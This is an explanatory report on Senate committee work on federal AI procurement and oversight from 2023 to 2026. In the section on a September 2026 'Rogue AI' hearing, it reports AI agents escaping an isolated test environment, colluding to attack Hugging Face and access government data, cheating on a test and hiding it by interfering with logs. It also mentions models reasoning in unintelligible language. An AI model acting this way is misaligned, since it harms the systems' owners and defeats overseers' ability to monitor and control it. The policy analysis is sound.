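The substitute excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, which the original bill had covered. The original gave OMB a year to "ensure" that agencies had implemented the act, but the substitute only required it to "facilitate" this. Contracts under the original would have limited a high-risk tool to the conditions it was designed for, while the substitute called for disclosure of the tool's intended purpose. The original also gave agencies a contractual "right" to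 suspend a dangerous tool, which the substitute changed to a term saying that an agency "may consider" suspending one.

Some of the changes made the bill more workable. The substitute required vendors to isolate only non-public government data, which is sensible because there is little reason to isolate data that anyone can download. It also gave OMB a year instead of 90 days to write its guidance, which is more realistic given OMB's record.

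### The dispute

The committee's report gives three examples of harm. A drug addiction risk model wrongly led to patients in severe pain being refused painkillers. The committee says an immigration court's translation tool led to a Pashto-speaking Afghan refugee being wrongly denied asylum. An algorithm that government-sponsored mortgage companies use denied applicants of color whose backgrounds were similar to those of white applicants.

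These cases show that automated systems can do serious damage, but they are weaker evidence for this bill. Only the immigration court case plainly involves a federal agency using AI. Several states used the addiction model, but the bill did not regulate states. In the mortgage case, the committee criticized the Federal Housing Finance Agency for lacking insight into how the algorithm scored people. That agency is one of the independent regulators that the substitute removed from the bill.

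The report's more general argument is stronger. Many agencies lack the technical staff to build AI, so they buy it, and without minimum standards they often do not get the information they need to judge it. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Committee Passes Peters and Tillis Bipartisan Bill to Ensure the Federal Government*, the founders of the AI Procurement Lab made the related argument that procurement's traditional focus on price, competition and innovation does not adequately address the oversight AI needs. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the American branch of the engineers' association IEEE also backed the bill.

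So did IBM, which the committee had not named as a supporter when Peters introduced the bill. Its executives said federal purchasing power could "set the bar" for trustworthy AI, a more hopeful view than Padilla had given Politico a year earlier. IBM is also a large contractor that can afford to produce the required documents. Small vendors would find that harder, and the substitute required GAO to report on how the act affected them.

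The arguments against the bill have to be inferred from what critics said about similar ideas. Paul's and Lankford's objections to new AI posts could also apply to this bill, although an agency could give the title to an existing official. Roberts's warning about overprotecting data applies to the bill's rules on isolating data.

The committee approved the bill 8 to 3 on July 31, 2024, with seven Democrats and Sinema in favor. The three votes against it came from Paul, Lankford and Scott, who had been present when the committee adopted the substitute by unanimous consent. The other four Republicans opposed the bill by proxy, and their votes did not count toward the result. The committee's report includes no minority views, so it does not explain any of these votes.

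No Republican on the committee supported PREPARED, although Romney, Scott and Hawley had supported the AI LEAD Act a year earlier. Each bill had a Republican cosponsor, but neither Cornyn nor Tillis sat on the committee, so the word "bipartisan" in Peters's press releases was little indication of committee support. The committee filed its report on PREPARED on December 16, 2024, 18 days before that Congress ended and the bill lapsed.

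### What OMB ordered without the bills

OMB acted without waiting for Congress. Its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, required chief AI officers at every agency and governance boards at the large ones. It also required impact assessments, real-world testing and monitoring for AI that affected people's rights or safety. M-24-18, issued that September, covered purchasing, including vendor documentation and the use of government data.

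The Trump administration replaced both Biden-era memos on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 kept the chief AI officers, their interagency council and the agency AI governance boards. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and told them to stop using systems that did not comply. M-25-22 set new purchasing rules, with more emphasis on competition and American-made AI.

| Safeguard in the bills | Biden's memoranda | Trump's memoranda |
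|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers and governance boards | Required | Required |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Required | Required |
| Human review or appeal | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |
| Notice to people whom a decision harms | Required, with exceptions | No separate duty |
| Agency consent before vendors train on its non-public data | Required | Required |
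| One-year limit on waivers | No | No |
| The three bans | No | No |

The current memoranda contain most of the AI LEAD Act's structure and many of PREPARED's safeguards. The main omissions are the bans, the hard limit on waivers and the changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. M-25-22 leaves each agency to put the required terms into its own contracts, so vendors may face different wording at different agencies. Agencies also do not always comply with the memoranda, as the missing risk information in the 2025 inventories showed.

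PREPARED would not have stopped every change Trump made. M-24-10 also used the phrase "principal basis" in its general definition, but it added a list of sensitive uses, including decisions on government benefits. AI for these uses was presumed to need safeguards if it "significantly influenced" the outcome, which would probably have covered a tool that ranks claims for a caseworker. PREPARED had no such list and set a minimum that agencies could exceed. Trump's narrower test is close to that minimum.

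OMB issued another purchasing memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025. It implements Trump's order against "woke AI" and requires contracts for large language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. The memorandum also requires agencies to ask vendors for some documentation about their models. PREPARED would have done the same for high-risk uses, but for a different purpose.

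Such rules are easily undone. M-24-18's requirements applied to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, and OMB replaced the memo 11 days later. If PREPARED had become law, repealing it would have taken an act of Congress. OMB might have carried it out slowly or written weak guidance, but agencies would still have had a legal duty to test high-risk systems, and Congress would still have received their waivers.

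### The AI LEAD Act returns in the House

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, revived the AI LEAD Act on April 27, 2026, as part of a much larger bill, H.R. 8516, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as his cosponsor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) repeats the 2023 substitute almost word for word, including the officers, the council, the coordination boards and the GAO reports. It adds a definition of "AI system" that excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors.

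H.R. 8516 does not include PREPARED's contract terms or its bans. Another section would have NIST write standards, including minimum requirements, for the AI that agencies use, and guidelines for testing the AI they buy. The bill went to seven House committees and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

The AI LEAD provisions would change less now than in 2023, because agencies already have chief AI officers under M-25-21. They would mainly stop a future OMB director from abolishing the posts by memorandum. But Lieu's bill also copies the old expiry clause, which ends the provisions 90 days after OMB issues its new directive on AI leadership, so OMB could still end the requirement whenever it chose.

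## The committee under Rand Paul since 2025

Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and Rand Paul of Kentucky became the committee's chairman in January 2025. The full committee did little on AI over the next two years. The committee's most prominent AI hearing in that period, held by a subcommittee in September 2026, dealt with AI developers rather than agencies that buy AI.

### Paul's priorities and his view of AI

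Paul said he chose this committee over another because Congress "must stand up once again for its constitutional role" (Office of Senator Rand Paul, *Dr. Rand Paul Assumes Chairmanship of Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs*, 2025). He planned to do this through oversight and investigations. His announcement did not mention AI.

As ranking member, Paul had given his view of AI at the May 2023 hearing on AI in government. He invoked George Orwell and told the committee that the government was spending taxpayers' money "to surveil and censor your protected speech." In remarks quoted by James in *Sen. Paul issues dire warning about government use of artificial intelligence*, he said AI would make this easier to do and harder to detect. He wanted Congress to find out how federal agencies were using AI to violate Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

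Peters mostly worried about systems that fail, such as the Michigan software that accused innocent people of fraud. Paul worried that agencies would use accurate tools to monitor people's opinions. Testing, vendor documents and trained buyers can catch a faulty benefits tool, but they do much less to prevent that kind of monitoring. Better procurement might even make the monitoring tools more effective.

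Peters and Paul shared some concerns about civil liberties. The PREPARED for AI Act would have banned agencies from acting against people after using biometric data to infer their political opinions, which is close to the abuse Paul described, but he voted against the bill. The AI inventories also serve his goal of finding out what agencies do, but only partly, because they leave out the intelligence agencies and national security systems, where much government surveillance takes place.

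Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a House bill closer to Paul's concern, the Preventing AI Censorship Act. It would let citizens sue if federal employees pressured an AI provider to restrict its models in ways that violated the First Amendment. The bill had not advanced by August 3, 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

### What the full committee did instead

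The committee's records for this period are mostly about spending, regulation, nominations and investigations. A 2025 committee announcement, *Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Advances Legislation and Nominations*, lists 16 bills, none with AI in its title. They include the Risky Research Review Act, the Stop Secret Spending Act and a bill to stop improper payments to dead people. Most passed without opposition, but the Risky Research Review Act drew two opposing votes, and the HONEST Act, on stock trading by officials, passed 8 to 7.

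In March 2026, the committee held a hearing on Markwayne Mullin's nomination as secretary of homeland security (GovInfo, 2026). In May it took up its part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. *Business Meeting on May 19, 2026* (Kilbride, 2026) records that Peters filed 170 amendments and offered 14. Republicans set aside all 14 by votes of 8 to 7. The clerk listed the amendments only by number, so some may have concerned AI.

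The next large markup, on August 6, began with a contempt of Congress resolution, which the committee approved 8 to 5. *Business Meeting on August 6, 2026* (Kilbride, 2026) then lists 15 bills, followed by more than 20 to name post offices. The 15 cover subjects such as ZIP codes, bonuses for federal employees who cut costs, and regulations issued at the end of a president's term, and none has AI in its title. The closest to Peters's work on procurement was the Skills-Based Federal Contracting Act, a House bill to limit education requirements for contractors' staff, which passed 10 to 0.

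PREPARED is on neither list, and Peters does not appear to have reintroduced it. Both lists also omit the Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act, which Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced in March 2025. The bill would have OMB use AI to search federal regulations for redundant or outdated rules, a purpose that fits the committee's interest in deregulation.

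These lists suggest that AI in government had become a lower priority than it was under Peters, though they do not cover every meeting, and a bill can deal with AI without naming it in the title. Paul's choices only partly explain the change, since Congress as a whole enacted little AI legislation in this period. Steptoe's selective tracker listed one new AI law by August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them.

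### Peters in the minority

As ranking member, Peters can introduce bills and question witnesses, but Paul, as chairman, decides what the committee takes up. Peters's main AI bill of 2025 was the AI and Critical Technology Workforce Framework Act, which he introduced in April with Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican. It would have NIST describe the tasks, knowledge and skills that AI jobs involve, much as an existing NIST framework does for cybersecurity. Employers and colleges could then use the same terms in job advertisements and courses.

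This measure was milder than the bills Peters had pushed as chairman. It would create a shared vocabulary for recruiting AI specialists, including in government, but would not require agencies to hire any or to test the systems they buy.

Peters was much harsher about President Trump's handling of AI. In the committee's *Peters Statement on President Trump’s Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, he said the administration had "gutted key cybersecurity and technology offices" and fired thousands of experts. He argued it was now "completely unprepared" to carry out its own order.

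The statement is undated but probably refers to the order Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to Legis1, that order required the secretaries of the treasury, homeland security and defense to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most advanced ones. The evident purpose was to let officials learn sooner what these models could do. A voluntary framework fitted Trump's wider position that the United States should hold back on AI regulation to compete with China.

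Peters's point about staff is serious because the benchmarking would require people with scarce technical skills. But he did not identify in his statement which offices had lost the staff needed for this order, so it does not establish that the departments could not do the work. In August 2025, Nextgov reported that the federal chief information officer hoped AI could mitigate the staffing losses, which would leave agencies using more AI with fewer people to check it.

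### The incidents behind the September 2026 hearing

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who voted for the AI LEAD Act in 2023, chairs the subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. On September 30, 2026, he held a subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

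The main incident was a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. The agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

Chris Painter described the attack to the senators. He is president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the attack. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their cybersecurity skills. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI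 Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

Shortly before the hearing, Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. Hawley had already opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify, but Altman declined. The company said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

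### Five witnesses

Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Painter wanted companies to tell the public more about what their most advanced models can do and about incidents involving them.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, asked for "embedded evaluations". Independent researchers would get the same access as employees and test models throughout development, including while a company was using them only internally. The Hugging Face agents did their damage during a test, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

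Hobbhahn also wanted companies to preserve models' written reasoning in a form people can read. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far off AI systems were from communicating in ways humans could not interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in unintelligible language, and Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical fix.

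Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, was most worried about companies using AI to build better AI. He wanted them to disclose incident logs and the share of computing power they use for research on alignment (making models follow human intentions) and control (containing models that do not). He also suggested that Congress could require companies to devote fewer resources to self-improving AI, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

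Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos described an attack in Monterrey, Mexico, in which a human attacker used an AI system to find a route toward a water utility's control network and try thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Gaudette said that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. He asked for updated laws on sharing threat information and for a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack. These measures would help against both human attackers and rogue agents, but would not make AI companies build safer agents.

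Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that hacking statutes often require proof of intent, and that a company whose AI agents break into a system may not have intended it. He thought victims could already try suing for negligence or defective products under state law, and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its powers against unfair or deceptive practices. But he expected "a lot of confusing case law" and preferred a new statute. He recommended a right to sue developers and deployers when their agents hack, and strict liability when people die or suffer serious physical injuries. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that the company was careless.

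The day before, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, in a case that may test existing law. The group asked for a court order barring OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

### How the senators divided

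Hawley treated AI agents as products whose makers should pay for the damage they cause. Most other Republicans were closer to Trump, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Rick Scott of Florida stressed the threat from the Chinese Communist Party and the need to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa said China would not pause if the United States did. Ashley Moody of Florida was more open to new rules, asking about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting.

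Trump had met AI executives at the White House on September 29. Several of their companies signed a safety commitment that included voluntary testing, and Trump called the commitment "morally binding." Hawley was unimpressed and accused companies of wanting to write their own regulations while seeking an exemption from antitrust law.

Democrats favored mandatory standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's ranking member, said voluntary commitments would not be enough and worried that companies might never report many incidents. Blumenthal promoted a bill he had sponsored with Hawley that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. The two had been pressing congressional leaders since mid-September for a vote on their AI legislation.

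Peters, a Democrat, shared some of the Republicans' concern about China. He said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", since slowing AI development could hurt the United States if China did not do the same. Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Hawley's answer was the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he was sponsoring with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, outlined three main provisions:

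- an agent's operator would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly letting it recklessly cause hacking damage
- a developer would face the same liability for failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking, if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack
- the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both

Murphy said that executives might even go to prison.

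In a case like Hugging Face, the developer test would probably depend on the precautions taken. A company testing its agents' hacking skills can hardly deny knowing that they might be able to hack, but it could argue that an isolated test environment was a reasonable safeguard, even if the agents found a way out.

The outline leaves some doubt about how careless a developer would have to be to be liable. Hawley had promised liability for "reckless" design, but "should have known" is normally a test for negligence, which is easier to prove. Neither standard is strict liability, so Hawley's remark at the hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it", describes Ohm's proposal better than his own bill.

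Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had only announced plans to introduce it. Either way, Hawley's subcommittee could publicize the bill but probably not approve it, because the Judiciary Committee handles federal criminal law. Murphy is also not a member of the Homeland Security committee.

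The hearing therefore differed greatly from those Peters held on procurement in 2023. Senators discussed how to protect government computers, but they mostly treated the government as a target of AI rather than a buyer of it. Some of the proposals resemble PREPARED, which would have made vendors disclose risks and report certain failures, but Painter and Hobbhahn wanted requirements for developers of the most advanced models whether or not they sold to the government.

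### A new chair in 2027

Peters announced in January 2025 that he would not seek another term, and he leaves the Senate on January 3, 2027. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of the chamber in the November 3, 2026 elections. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (K&L Gates, 2026) put their majority at 54 seats or more.

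Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who ranks just below Peters among the committee's Democrats, is in line to replace Paul as chair. She named AI regulation as a top priority for January, according to *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (Ganley and Shanahan, 2026). In a November 18 post, reproduced on Votewiser's *Margaret Wood Hassan NH Democratic Senator*, she promised that one of the committee's first hearings would be on AI safety. She was responding to an investigation in which four major AI platforms produced viable plans for terrorist attacks.

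Hassan's questions at the 2023 hearings showed that she is also interested in the government's own AI. But the hearing she has promised, like Hawley's, is about dangers from commercial AI.

She will have a stronger tool than Hawley's invitation to Altman. Under current rules, the committee's chair can issue a subpoena alone after notifying the ranking member, which most Senate chairs cannot do, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*. The committee could change that rule when the new Congress begins.
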